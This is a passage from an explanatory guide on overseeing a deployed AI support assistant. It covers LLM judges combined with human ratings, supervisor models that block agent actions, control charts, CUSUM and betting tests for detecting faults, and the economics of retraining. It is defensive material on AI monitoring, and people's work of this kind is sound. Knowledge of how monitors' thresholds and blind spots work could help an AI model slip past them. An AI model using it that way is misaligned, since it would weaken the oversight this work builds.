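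### Combining human and judge ratings

A safer approach is to collect some human ratings at every check. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses these to correct a much larger number of judge ratings. People and the judge both rate a small random sample, and the judge alone rates a large batch. In a later version called PPI++, the estimate is

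human bad rate in the sample + λ × (judge's flagged rate in the batch − judge's flagged rate in the sample)

If the sample happens to contain unusually few replies of the kind the judge flags, the second part adjusts for it, and the weight λ determines how strongly. In the original method λ is 1, while PPI++ chooses the value that minimizes the variance.

With the example's judge, a λ of 1 would make the variance at least 2.6 times that of the human ratings alone, because the adjustment would add too much of the judge's error. The best λ is about 0.24, which makes 500 human ratings and 10,000 judge ratings as precise as about 600 human ratings. The judge ratings cost $100 and save $200, so the gain is modest. A judge with a specificity of 0.99 would nearly halve the variance.

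The human ratings have to come from current traffic. If the overseer kept the old sample, in which 2% of replies were bad and the judge flagged 6.5%, the estimate after a fault would be 2% + 0.24 × (8.0% − 6.5%), or about 2.4%, while the true rate would be 4%. Lee and colleagues prefer the older correction because it remains valid when the share of bad replies changes, provided that the judge's error rates don't. With fresh human ratings, the overseer doesn't have to assume that either the share or the error rates stay the same, but it has to pay people at every check.

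The judge's ratings are more useful for deciding which replies people should look at. In a two-stage check, the judge rates all 500 replies and people rate only the ones it flags. If people make no mistakes, the checks compare as follows:

| Check of 500 replies | Cost, healthy worker | Count, healthy worker | Count after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rate all | $1,000 | 10 | 20 |
| Judge rates all | $5 | 33 | 40 |
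| Judge rates all, people rate its flags | $70 | 8 | 16 |

The two-stage check separates the healthy and faulty states almost as well as the $1,000 check, because people remove the judge's false flags. Because it costs $70, the best interval between checks falls from about 13 days to three or four. Finding one bad reply costs about $9, compared with $100 when people rate randomly chosen replies. But a fault the judge cannot detect, like the one with the unseen refund policy, never reaches the second stage.

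People therefore need to rate some of the replies that the judge passed. Suppose the judge rates 10,000 replies, and people rate 160 that it flagged and 340 that it passed. With the same weighting as in targeted sampling, the random error is 0.4 percentage points. This estimate is as precise as one from about 1,200 random human ratings, twice as good as PPI++ for the same $1,100. People also find about 40 bad replies instead of 10. If the judge gets worse, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased.

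When a judge gives scores instead of a yes or no, the overseer can accept the clear cases and send only the doubtful ones to people. This works only if the clear cases really are clear, so people have to check a random sample of them. The scores also have to vary, but in one of Kumar and colleagues' tests with a five-point scale, 192 of 298 responses got a 5.

### When the worker acts on the ratings

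False flags do fairly little damage when they are only counted, since a larger sample or a second look can deal with them. They do more when a system changes its output in response to each flag. Kumar and colleagues tested this with repair loops in which a judge reported errors, the worker revised its answer, and an automatic check scored the result against the requirements or the known answer.

The largest test used 1,080 responses to instructions with 1,664 checkable requirements, such as a word limit or a compulsory keyword. The workers were two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. Smaller tests used only the Llama model, on factual questions and arithmetic problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash. In two comparison conditions, the worker got either a perfectly accurate report of its failures or only an instruction to revise.

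| Score after one round of revision | Instructions | Factual questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the relevant material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the relevant material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No report, only "revise" | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Perfectly accurate report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

Feedback from the judge without the relevant material lowered the worker's scores on instructions and factual questions. The loss on arithmetic was small enough to be chance. On instructions, the worker fixed 90 requirements and broke 331 when it revised using the judge's reports, but fixed 98 and broke 56 when it was simply asked to revise. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331, and the worker broke the other 146 while editing something else. Over three rounds on a subset of 300 responses, the score fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then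 68%.

The instruction test put the judge at an unusually large disadvantage because it saw neither the instruction nor a list of the requirements. In a follow-up, the judge saw the user's request with only the requirements removed, as if they were in a hidden system prompt, and the score still fell by 8 points. The question-answering test is closer to ordinary use because the judge saw the question and the answer, but not the source material. The score fell by 3.7 points in that test, only slightly more than the 3.0 points lost when the worker merely had to revise, so most of the loss may have come from revision itself.

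Giving the judge the material did not always help either. With Gemini as the judge, the gain on factual questions could have been due to chance, and the arithmetic score fell slightly. When Kumar and colleagues replaced Gemini with Claude Haiku 4.5, the judge raised all three scores by 6 to 16 points when it had the material, and again lowered all three when it did not.

The workers in these tests rewrote single answers and were not retrained. Retraining on false flags is a different process, but the tests imply that in any automatic repair, a judge without the current refund policy should not determine what the support assistant rewrites.

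### Knowing when to step in

An overseer that can block or replace an action has to decide before it knows the outcome. Canale and Soulis measured how well five models do this. In their simulated shop, AI workers issued refunds, cancelled orders and sent e-mails. Before each irreversible action, a supervisor saw everything the worker had done so far. It could replace one action per run with its own. The test used 87 recorded runs, 62 heading for failure and 25 for success.

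To measure the effect of an intervention, the researchers restored the shop to its state just before that step, carried out the supervisor's action, and let the worker continue five times. They then did the same with the worker's original action and subtracted its success rate from the supervisor's, so that the supervisor got no credit for recoveries that would have happened anyway. They also deducted 5 points for each intervention.

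| Supervisor | Net benefit, in points | Stepped in on failing runs | False alarms | Output tokens per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.1 | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | 5,906 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.5 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 8,660 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21.7 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | 1,732 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19.7 | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | 1,766 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.1 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 1,008 |

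All five supervisors stepped in on nearly every failing run, so they differed mainly in whether their timing and actions were useful. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to act early and usually made the worker read another document or record, but the worker could still repeat its mistake afterwards. When GPT-6.1 Sol was given the complete failed runs and told that they had failed, its corrections raised the success rate by 45 points, compared with 31 points live. Of the four models that Canale and Soulis tested both ways, it was the only one with a clear gap between the two results. Still, a company that chooses its supervisor by how well it explains old failures could choose a poor one.

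The two leading supervisors also wrote the most before deciding. Gemini made about ten decisions and produced about 59,000 tokens per run, which would cost about 15 cents at $2.50 per million tokens. That is reasonable for a run in which several customers may get refunds, but it is 15 times the price of a one-cent rating.

False alarms did almost no harm here, since the worker usually completed the task anyway. However, Canale and Soulis had chosen successful runs that nearly always succeeded again after a restart, so false alarms might do more harm in less reliable runs. The false-alarm rates are also imprecise. An observed rate of 2 in 25 is consistent with a true rate between 1% and 26%.

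Most of the runs in the test were heading for failure, but only 2% of a healthy support assistant's replies are bad. If only 2% of runs were heading for failure and the measured rates held, about four in five of Gemini's interventions would be false alarms. Its net benefit would shrink from 29 points to about 0.4 points per run, assuming it had no effect on successful runs. Claude Haiku 5.5 would do about as well as Gemini, because it raised the fewest false alarms. GPT-6 Luna would lose about a point per run, because the harm from interrupting so many successful runs would outweigh the benefit of preventing failures.

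## Setting the rating threshold and the trigger

The judge in the running example catches 80% of bad replies and passes 95% of good ones, but both figures depend on the rating threshold. If a company raises this threshold, more replies count as bad, so the company must also raise the trigger for the whole check, or a healthy worker will set off the alarm.

### The rating threshold

Suppose the judge scores each reply from 1 to 10. The table uses invented figures to show how three thresholds would sort a healthy worker's daily output of 2,000 bad replies and 98,000 good ones.

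| Scores that count as bad | Sensitivity | Specificity | Bad replies missed | Good replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | 0.50 | 0.995 | 1,000 | 490 |
| Below 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 400 | 4,900 |
| Below 7 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 100 | 19,600 |

If each flag leads to some action, the costs of the two errors determine the best threshold. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) sets out the calculation. Let p be the probability that a reply is bad, c_FP the cost of acting on a good reply, and c_FN the cost of leaving a bad one alone. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p)·c_FP, and not acting has an expected cost of p·c_FN. The two are equal at

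p = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

and acting is cheaper whenever p is higher than that.

A missed bad reply costs $0.50 in the example. Suppose the system withholds flagged replies and has a slower model answer instead, which costs $0.05 for each good reply withheld. Flagging a reply is then worthwhile if the probability that it is bad exceeds 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 flags another 600 bad replies and 4,410 good ones. About 12% of these are bad, so the change is worthwhile. Raising it from 5 to 7 flags another 300 bad replies and 14,700 good ones. Only 2% of these are bad, so the change is not worthwhile. The errors cost $525 a day with a threshold of 3, $445 with 5 and $1,030 with 7.

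If a bad reply cost $5 instead, the break-even probability would fall to 1%, and 7 would be the best of the three. Doctors reason the same way. A low probability of disease can count as high risk if missing the disease would be very harmful, as *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

It is safer to ask the judge only for a score, measure how often replies with that score are bad, and have an ordinary program apply the cut-off. The alternative is to tell the judge how harmful each kind of error is and let it decide what to flag, but *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* reports that untuned models fail even at this simple kind of decision, because they change their stated probability or weigh the harms incorrectly.

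The best threshold for withholding replies isn't necessarily the best for raising an alarm. A false flag in a count does no harm by itself, but it adds random variation that can hide a fault. With the threshold at 3, the judge flags 1.5% of a healthy worker's replies and 2.5% of a faulty one's. It misses half the bad replies, yet a check of 500 replies would catch the fault about 18% of the time, compared with 6% at a threshold of 5. A fault that produced only mildly bad replies could go undetected with the threshold at 3. Since the overseer can store the scores, it can use one threshold for withholding and another for counting. The calculations below keep the threshold at 5.

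### A control-chart trigger

Shewhart's control chart has a version for proportions, the *p-chart*. If a share p of replies is normally bad, the share in a random check of n replies varies with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The upper limit lies three standard deviations above the normal share:

limit = p + 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

With perfect ratings, p is 0.02 and n is 500. The standard deviation is 0.0063, so the limit is 0.0388, or 19.4 bad replies, and the alarm goes off at 20. A healthy worker reaches 20 in about 0.3% of checks. A worker whose share of bad replies has risen to 4% reaches it in about 53% of checks, so a single check misses the fault nearly half the time.

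The limit's accuracy depends on the estimate of p. University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* distinguishes between limits calculated from initial data and limits based on a set standard. Suppose a company estimates p from one initial check of 500 replies. If it measured 1.4%, one standard deviation too low, it would set the trigger at 15 bad replies, and about 8% of checks on a healthy worker would raise false alarms. If it measured 2.6%, one standard deviation too high, it would set the trigger at 24, and a check would catch the fault only about 21% of the time. Rating 5,000 replies at the start would cut the random error in the estimate from 0.6 percentage points to 0.2.

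A p-chart also has a lower limit, three standard deviations below the normal share. Here it is 0.6 bad replies per check, so a check with no bad replies falls outside it. A healthy worker would produce such a result in about one check in 24,000. A broken rating form or a rater who passes everything is a more likely explanation than a sudden improvement.

The judge's ratings need their own limit, based on the 6.5% of replies it flags when the worker is healthy. For 500 ratings, the limit is 9.8%, so the alarm goes off at 50 flags. After the fault, the judge flags 8.0% of replies, or 40 on average, and the chance of reaching 50 is only about 6%. With 2,500 ratings, the flag rate varies less by chance, so the limit falls to 8.0%, or 200 flags. A faulty worker produces 200 flags on average, so the chance of catching the fault returns to about half.

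### The detection delay of three designs

If a check can miss a fault, the detection delay depends on both the interval T and the chance q of catching the fault at each check. A fault waits T/2 on average for the first check. Each miss adds another T, and the average number of misses is 1/q − 1. The average delay is therefore

T/2 + T(1/q − 1) = T(1/q − 1/2)

| Design | q | Average delay | Ratings, per day | Undetected faults, per day |
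|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 human ratings every 14 days | 53% | about 19 days | $71 | about $215 |
| 500 judge ratings every day | 6% | about 16 days | $5 | about $175 |
| 2,500 judge ratings every day | 51% | about 1.5 days | $25 | about $16 |

The last column is the delay times the fault's extra cost of $1,000 a day, divided by the 90 days between faults. The small daily judge check is much cheaper than the human check every two weeks, but it is so insensitive that it catches faults only slightly sooner. Spending another $20 a day on ratings shortens the delay by two weeks. More frequent human checks wouldn't match that. One every eight days would cost $125 a day and still take 11 days to find a fault.

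The comparison assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. If its specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.93, a check of 2,500 will raise an alarm about four times in five even though the worker hasn't changed. The smaller check would do so about one time in eight, because its greater random variation hides changes in the judge as well as in the worker. If the judge instead becomes less sensitive, a fault can go undetected for months.

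The comparison also assumes that checks are independent and that their results vary only through sampling error. But a product launch or a holiday can change the mix of questions. If the flagged share for a healthy worker varied from day to day by half a percentage point on top of sampling error, the 2,500-reply design would raise a false alarm about every two months, instead of about every year and a half. A company can allow for this by calculating the standard deviation from the results of past checks rather than from the formula.

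Before acting on the judge's alarm, the company could have people rate 500 randomly chosen replies, at a cost of $1,000. With a threshold of 15 bad replies, it could distinguish a healthy worker from a faulty one about nine times in ten.

The two-stage check, in which people rate only the replies the judge flags, is less affected by changes in specificity. Its trigger would be 17 confirmed bad replies in 500. If it ran every three days, each check would have a 43% chance of catching the fault, the average delay would be between five and six days, and the cost would be about $23 a day.

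### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A false-alarm rate that looks small for one check can be large over a year. If each weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of getting through 52 checks without one is 0.95^52, or about 7%. The company therefore has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing goes wrong. For perfect ratings and a check of 500, the possible triggers compare as follows:

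| Alarm at | False alarm in one check | At least one false alarm in 52 checks | Chance of catching the fault, per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bad replies | 4.7% | 92% | 85% |
| 18 | 1.3% | 50% | 71% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 15% | 53% |
| 22 | 0.06% | 3% | 35% |

SAS's *PCHART Statement* lets the user set the limits as either a multiple of the standard deviation or a false-alarm probability. The second option is clearer, provided the user first works out how many checks there will be.

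The problem is worse when a system tests after every new rating. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a monitor that compares a judge's scores with fixed human ratings. When nothing changed, an ordinary significance test at the 5% level, repeated on a rolling window as each observation arrived, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on assistant replies and 67% of runs on summaries. Li calls this repeated testing the industry's default practice. In 16 of 60 runs on assistant replies with a real change, the alarm came before the change, so some of the test's apparently quick detections were false alarms.

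One response is to set the limit very high. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly monitoring of 189 commercial model endpoints for more than four months to detect unannounced changes to the models. That amounts to about half a million tests, so a limit of three standard deviations would produce hundreds of false alarms. The researchers reported a change only if the test statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean and also exceeded a fixed minimum, which excluded small shifts. Without independent records of the real changes, nobody can tell how many this rule missed.

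A company could instead divide its tolerance for false alarms among the checks. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5%, it would allow each of 52 weekly checks a false-alarm chance of about 0.1%. The trigger would rise to 22, and the chance of catching the fault would fall to 35% per check. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows that such corrections use the evidence inefficiently. If the checks all use the accumulated data, each one overlaps with those before it, but the correction counts each as a separate chance of a false alarm.

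### Cumulative-sum charts

A p-chart judges each check alone. If the judge flags 41, 44, 39 and 43 replies in successive checks, none reaches the limit of 50, although four results so far above the usual 32.5 would be unlikely from a healthy worker. A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds up such excesses. For 500 judge ratings a day, it could work like this:

1. Start a running total at zero.
2. After each check, add the number of flags and subtract 36, which is about halfway between the healthy average of 32.5 and the faulty average of 40.
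3. If the total is negative, set it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches 22.

In this invented run, the fault begins just before the fourth check:

| Check | Flags | Flags − 36 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 39 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 30 | −6 | 0 |
| 4 | 42 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 37 | 1 | 7 |
| 6 | 45 | 9 | 16 |
| 7 | 35 | −1 | 15 |
| 8 | 41 | 5 | 20 |
| 9 | 43 | 7 | 27, alarm |

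The reset in step 3 prevents months of good results from offsetting the bad results that follow a new fault. By a standard approximation, this chart catches the fault after about six checks on average, compared with 16 for the p-chart on the same ratings. Both charts raise a false alarm about once every year and a half, and both cost $5 a day.

How much a CUSUM helps depends on the size of the change relative to the random variation. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an open textbook, gives the average number of readings before an alarm. Its CUSUM subtracts half a standard deviation from each reading and raises an alarm when the total passes five standard deviations. The last column is for a weighted average that gives the newest reading a weight of 0.4 and the previous average 0.6.

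| Change, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | CUSUM | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 58 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 13 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

With 500 judge ratings, the example's fault moves the count by about 1.4 standard deviations, so accumulating evidence across checks helps a lot. With 2,500 ratings, the fault moves the count by three standard deviations, and the simpler Shewhart chart works just as well. The weighted average does well in both cases, so it is a reasonable choice when nobody knows how large the next fault will be.

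The textbook also describes a *head start* for the period after a repair. The total begins at half the alarm limit instead of zero, so the alarm comes sooner if the repair failed. For a change of one standard deviation, this cuts the average delay from 10.4 readings to 6.4, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 readings to 430. An obvious use is monitoring a newly retrained worker.

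These methods are well established outside AI. *Control charts* (2021), part of an ISO standard, covers CUSUMs for pass-or-fail results as well as measurements. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) notes that Page's CUSUM, which dates from 1954, in theory approaches the shortest possible detection delay as false alarms become rarer. That result applies when the overseer knows the distribution of ratings before and after the change. A company usually knows the earlier distribution from experience but has to guess the later one.

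### Tests that stay valid at every look

An *anytime-valid* test keeps its false-alarm rate within a set limit however often someone looks at the results and whenever they stop. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the worker's bad share is 4% rather than 2%. Each bad reply multiplies the gambler's money by 0.04/0.02, or 2, and each good reply multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. If the worker is healthy, the gambler gains nothing on average. By Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20. In general, raising an alarm when the money reaches 1/α dollars keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most α. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes the same rule for detecting, step by step, that a single task is going wrong.

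A first check with 20 bad replies in 500 would multiply the gambler's dollar by about 53 and raise the alarm at once. A check with 10 bad replies would divide it by about 24. After ten such healthy checks, the gambler would have less than a trillionth of a dollar, and it would then take about nine average checks of a faulty worker to reach $20.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that Gary Lorden analysed in 1971. The overseer starts a new test at every check and raises an alarm when any of them fires. This weakens the guarantee. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ checks. With δ at 5%, that average could be as low as 20. To guarantee an average of 500, δ has to be 0.2%, which means waiting until one of the gamblers has $500.

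The gambler needs to specify the faulty rate in advance. Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid this by using confidence bounds:

1. Rate a sample while the worker is healthy and calculate an upper bound on its bad share.
2. After each new rating or batch, calculate a lower bound on the bad share since monitoring began, using a formula that remains valid at every look.
3. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a chosen tolerance.

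The tolerance keeps the alarm from firing for changes that do little harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read handwritten digits, then altered the images in several ways, with the tolerance set at 10 percentage points of error. Of these changes, only shifting the digits' position consistently raised the alarm, although a person would arguably find it the mildest. An alarm that fired for any change in the images would have fired for the harmless ones too.

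When conditions vary over time, this guarantee concerns the average since monitoring began, which can be very slow to reflect a change. Suppose the tolerance is one percentage point and 2% of the support assistant's replies have been bad for 90 days. If the share then rises to 4%, the running average takes another 90 days to reach 3%, even if every reply is rated correctly. A company that uses the method for months therefore has to restart it regularly or run overlapping tests. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) uses such bounds to detect changes and shows that the expected delay shrinks as the harm grows.

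Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, added judge ratings to Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. At each step they had one reliably labelled answer and 15 that only a second model had labelled. They made the questions harder from step 200, and the true average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for the reliable labels alone. Better judges led to earlier alarms, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 compared with 509 with the weakest judge. Most of the delay remained, however, and the usual setting in these experiments allowed a false-alarm probability of 25%, which is high if each alarm leads to a retrain. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) cites a 2025 result that correcting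 a judge's ratings with human labels reduces the number of human labels needed by at most half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it rates.

Li compared a betting test with a Page–Hinkley detector, a close relative of the CUSUM, whose limit Li set using simulated runs without a change. Both kept false alarms below 10%. When Li replaced the judge with a slightly more lenient model, the betting test detected the change in 97% of runs on assistant replies and 83% on summaries, compared with 8% and 40% for Page–Hinkley. This is only one comparison, Li designed the betting test, and a CUSUM tuned to the size of the change might have done better. The CUSUM is easier to set up and explain when the fault's size is roughly known and the timetable is fixed. The betting test is more attractive when ratings arrive irregularly or the company has too few healthy runs to calibrate a limit.

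None of these alarms identifies the cause by itself. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a change can come from the users' prompts, the model, its reference documents, its tools or the rules it follows. *WATCH* (2025) offers a partial diagnosis. It adapts to mild changes in the inputs, and when a harmful change raises an alarm, it distinguishes inputs unlike any seen before from a change in what counts as the right answer.

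### Separate limits for firing and clearing

The overseer needs a rule for ending an alarm. If the alarm fires at 20 bad replies and clears at 19, a worker that is still faulty has a 47% chance of clearing it at the next check. The alarm would go on and off while the fault continued, and each new alarm might start another repair.

Setting a lower limit for clearing the alarm than for triggering it prevents most of this. Suppose the alarm still fires at 20 but clears only at 13 or fewer. A faulty worker then has about a 6% chance of clearing it at the next check, and a healthy one has about an 87% chance. If the rule requires two such checks in a row, the faulty worker's chance falls to 0.4%, while the healthy worker's is 75%. This rule lengthens the wait after a successful repair, so the second check should follow soon after the first.

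### Separate triggers for severe and local faults

A count of bad replies gives a reply that discloses a customer record the same weight as a clumsy answer about delivery times. If a check contains 10 ordinary bad replies and one disclosure, the count is 11, far below the trigger of 20. An average score also obscures the disclosure, because if the usual score is 8 out of 10, one reply that scores 1 lowers the average of 500 replies by only 0.014 points.

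Severe outputs therefore need their own trigger, and for a $100,000 disclosure it should be a single confirmed case. The rating threshold has to change as well. A human rating costs $2, so it is worth getting one for any reply with more than a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing such a loss. Replies that contain personal data have about a 1 in 10,000 chance, five times that threshold. Because retraining takes seven days, similar replies should be blocked as soon as a disclosure is confirmed.

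A pooled count can also hide a fault in one kind of request. Suppose refund questions make up 5% of traffic, and the share of bad replies to them jumps from 2% to 20%. The overall share rises only from 2% to 2.9%, and a check of 500 replies has about a 10% chance of reaching the trigger. Among the 25 or so refund replies in that check, the average number of bad ones rises from 0.5 to 5. If the company monitors 20 such categories and sets a trigger of five bad replies for each, it will catch the fault in about 58% of checks. The chance of a false alarm across all 20 categories is about 0.2% per check.

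Li found the same effect in simulation. When quality fell in only one topic and on one criterion, a monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the drop, even when a strong judge rated 30% of the items. Monitors that tracked each topic separately detected it with the same number of strong ratings. At Li's prices, a rating cost about 0.02 cents from the cheap judge and 0.16 cents from the strong one. Separate tracking needs no extra ratings, but each category needs a stricter limit so that false alarms don't add up.

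## Deciding whether a retrain is worth its cost

An alarm shows only that the ratings have changed. The worker may not be the cause, and even if it is, a quicker or cheaper fix than retraining may work. In the running example, a retrain costs $20,000 and takes seven days, so it is worth spending a few hours finding the cause first.

### Other responses to an alarm

| What changed | Typical sign | First response |
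|---|---|---|
| The judge | It gives new scores to a stored set of old replies | Repair the judge and leave the worker alone |
| The mix of questions | The bad share is steady within each category | Recalculate the trigger |
| A tool or data source | Failures begin when the tool changes | Repair the tool or undo the change |
| The prompt or the worker's version | Failures begin with a release | Restore the earlier version |
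| The right answers | Bad replies cluster in one topic and follow an old rule | Put the new rule in the prompt |

*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) describes a commercial monitoring service and includes an example of a data-source fault. An alert shows that the model's input has the wrong number of columns, and an operator finds that another program has stopped encoding a feature as the model expects. Rolling back that program's deployment may be the quickest fix, since retraining would at best adapt the model to an error that is about to be corrected.

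Restoring an earlier worker wouldn't help with a changed refund policy, because that worker lacks the new policy too. A filter that sends refund questions to a slower model with the new policy might help. Suppose these questions account for all the extra bad replies and make up 5% of the traffic, or 5,000 questions a day. If the slower model answers them for $0.05 each, the filter costs $250 a day and prevents $1,000 of daily damage. It also weakens the case for retraining. The fault now costs $250 a day instead of $1,000, so a retrain that would have paid for itself in 20 days would now take 80.

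Pausing the assistant altogether would be a poor response to this fault. If answering a question takes a person as long as rating a reply, having people answer all 100,000 questions would cost $200,000 a day. A pause makes more sense when the possible harm is severe or of unknown size, and when few people depend on the system.

While OpenAI had paused internal use of a long-running model, staff turned the failures they had seen into new tests. They also found that their models became worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, and trained the model to remember them better. Before restoring limited access under the new monitor, they gave users a better view of what the model was doing. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been adjusting it to interrupt less often. Because several things changed together, nobody can tell how much of the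 improvement came from retraining.

### When a retrain pays for itself

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put the cost of retraining and the cost of errors into one formula. Let N be the number of predictions in each period, e the cost of a wrong one, and c the cost of a retrain. Then

total cost = eN × (α × number of retrains + sum of the error rates in all periods)

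where α = c/(eN). Each period's error rate is that of the model in use at the time. The ratio α expresses the price of a retrain in periods during which every prediction is wrong.

In the running example, with a day as the period, eN = 100,000 × $0.50 = $50,000 and α = 0.4. The fault adds 0.02 to the sum each day, so a retrain pays for itself if the fault would otherwise last more than 0.4/0.02 = 20 days.

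Those 20 days begin when the new worker goes into service. That takes a week here, though Regol and colleagues assume it happens at once, so the fault has to last 27 days from the start of retraining. A new refund policy will easily last that long, but a three-week rush of unusual questions before a holiday won't, and for that the company should use a filter or put up with the errors. It should also wait if it plans to replace the worker within three weeks.

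The calculation so far holds only if the fault is real. If half of all alarms are false, a retrain saves only half as much on average, and the break-even point doubles to 40 days of service. Spending $1,000 on human ratings to check the alarm is then well worth it, because half the time it prevents an unnecessary $20,000 retrain.

Regol and colleagues also prove that the best schedule over T periods contains at most T − √(α/L) retrains, where L is the largest possible difference in error rate between models trained in successive periods. If this limit is below 1, the best schedule has no retrains. But the limit is very loose. In the running example, with L at 0.02, it allows up to 85 retrains in 90 days.

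### Estimating the cost of waiting

In practice nobody knows how long a fault will last or how much a new model would improve on the old one. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) presents an algorithm called CARA that estimates the loss from keeping the old model. For each query, meaning an incoming case whose answer is not known, CARA weights the model's errors on newly labelled cases by how closely those cases resemble the query. It adds up the results and subtracts the same sum calculated on the model's training data to get the *staleness cost*.

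The weighting matters when a change affects cases that users don't ask about. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis imagine a firm that predicts house prices for mansion buyers. If only the prices of studio apartments have changed, retraining would do little for these customers. The subtraction accounts for queries shifting toward cases the model has always handled poorly. Errors rise, but if the data have not changed, retraining would produce the same model again. This may happen with a support assistant when customers start asking harder questions under an unchanged policy.

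The simplest version of CARA retrains when the staleness cost passes a threshold. A second version applies the threshold to the total staleness cost since the last retrain, and a third retrains at fixed intervals. For each version, a search over past data finds the settings that would have cost least.

Across nine test streams, the simplest version of CARA cost 6% to 67% more than the best schedule in hindsight. ADWIN, a standard detector that compares newer data with older data and calls for a retrain when they differ, cost 74% to 628% more. However, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis measured these costs with CARA's own estimate of staleness. ADWIN was more accurate than CARA on all three real datasets when averaged over the retraining costs they tried. On electricity prices, ADWIN reached 72% accuracy with 20 retrains, while CARA reached 68% with between two and three. Whether four points of accuracy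 are worth at least 17 more retrains depends entirely on α.

Regol and colleagues forecast the errors directly, including those of models that nobody has trained yet:

1. Take the models and datasets from past periods, and measure each model's error rate on its own and every later period's data.
2. Fit a simple regression that predicts the error rate from when a model was trained, when it is used, the gap between the two, and how much the data have shifted.
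3. Turn each prediction into a range of possible error rates, with probabilities.
4. Add up the possible costs until the end of the planning period, once for retraining now and once for keeping the old model. Both sums include the later retrains that the same rule would choose.
5. For each option, find the cost that it stays below with 95% probability. Retrain if that figure is lower for retraining.
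6. Add the new results to the data and repeat in the next period.

Using the 95% figure makes the rule cautious about uncertain forecasts. Regol and colleagues compared this figure with the median on six datasets, and it did better on five.

The tests of the rule covered five real and two synthetic datasets, at ten values of α each. The rule had the lowest overall cost on six of the seven, and CARA had a slightly lower cost on flight delays. The rule's advantage varied a lot. On photographs of wild animals, its cost was 18% lower than that of the next best method (in only three trials), while on fake restaurant reviews the difference was about a tenth of a percent.

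In the electricity data, the choice changes with the cost of a retrain. Costs are in units of eN, and the number of retrains is an average over several trials.

| Method | Retrains, α = 0.9 | Total cost | Retrains, α = 0.1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best schedule in hindsight | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |
| Forecasting rule | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| CARA | 0 | 2.78 | 0.33 | 2.73 |
| ADWIN, 5% significance level | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |

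ADWIN retrains equally often at both prices because it doesn't take the price into account. The forecasting rule does, and it comes closest to the best schedule at both prices, although at the low price it still retrains less than half as often as it should. Its small lead over CARA at the high price probably isn't meaningful. Neither CARA nor the best schedule retrained at that price, so their costs should be identical, and the gap of 0.10 between them suggests the rows come from slightly different runs.

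The formula needs a value for α, which a company can only estimate. On the one dataset where Regol and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong estimate, the total cost rose by more than 1% only when the estimate was far off, and overestimating α raised the cost more than underestimating it.

A support assistant would have more trouble supplying the history. The main experiments used seven past periods, with a trained model for each. At one retrain every 90 days, seven periods would take 21 months to collect, and training seven models just to make forecasts would cost $140,000. Regol and colleagues report good results with less history. But a rule of this kind extrapolates from past patterns, and the date of the next change in refund policy is unlikely to follow one.

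### A fixed schedule against a trigger

A company could also retrain at regular intervals, regardless of alarms. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared the two approaches in 3,933 simulated runs. A classifier made predictions one at a time and received the right answer after each. It could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times per run. One policy spread the retrains evenly, another retrained when the average error over the last 200 predictions passed a threshold, and a third used ADWIN. In the synthetic runs, the data changed after 5,000 of 10,000 predictions. The table gives the accuracy after the change for models that were not updated between retrains.

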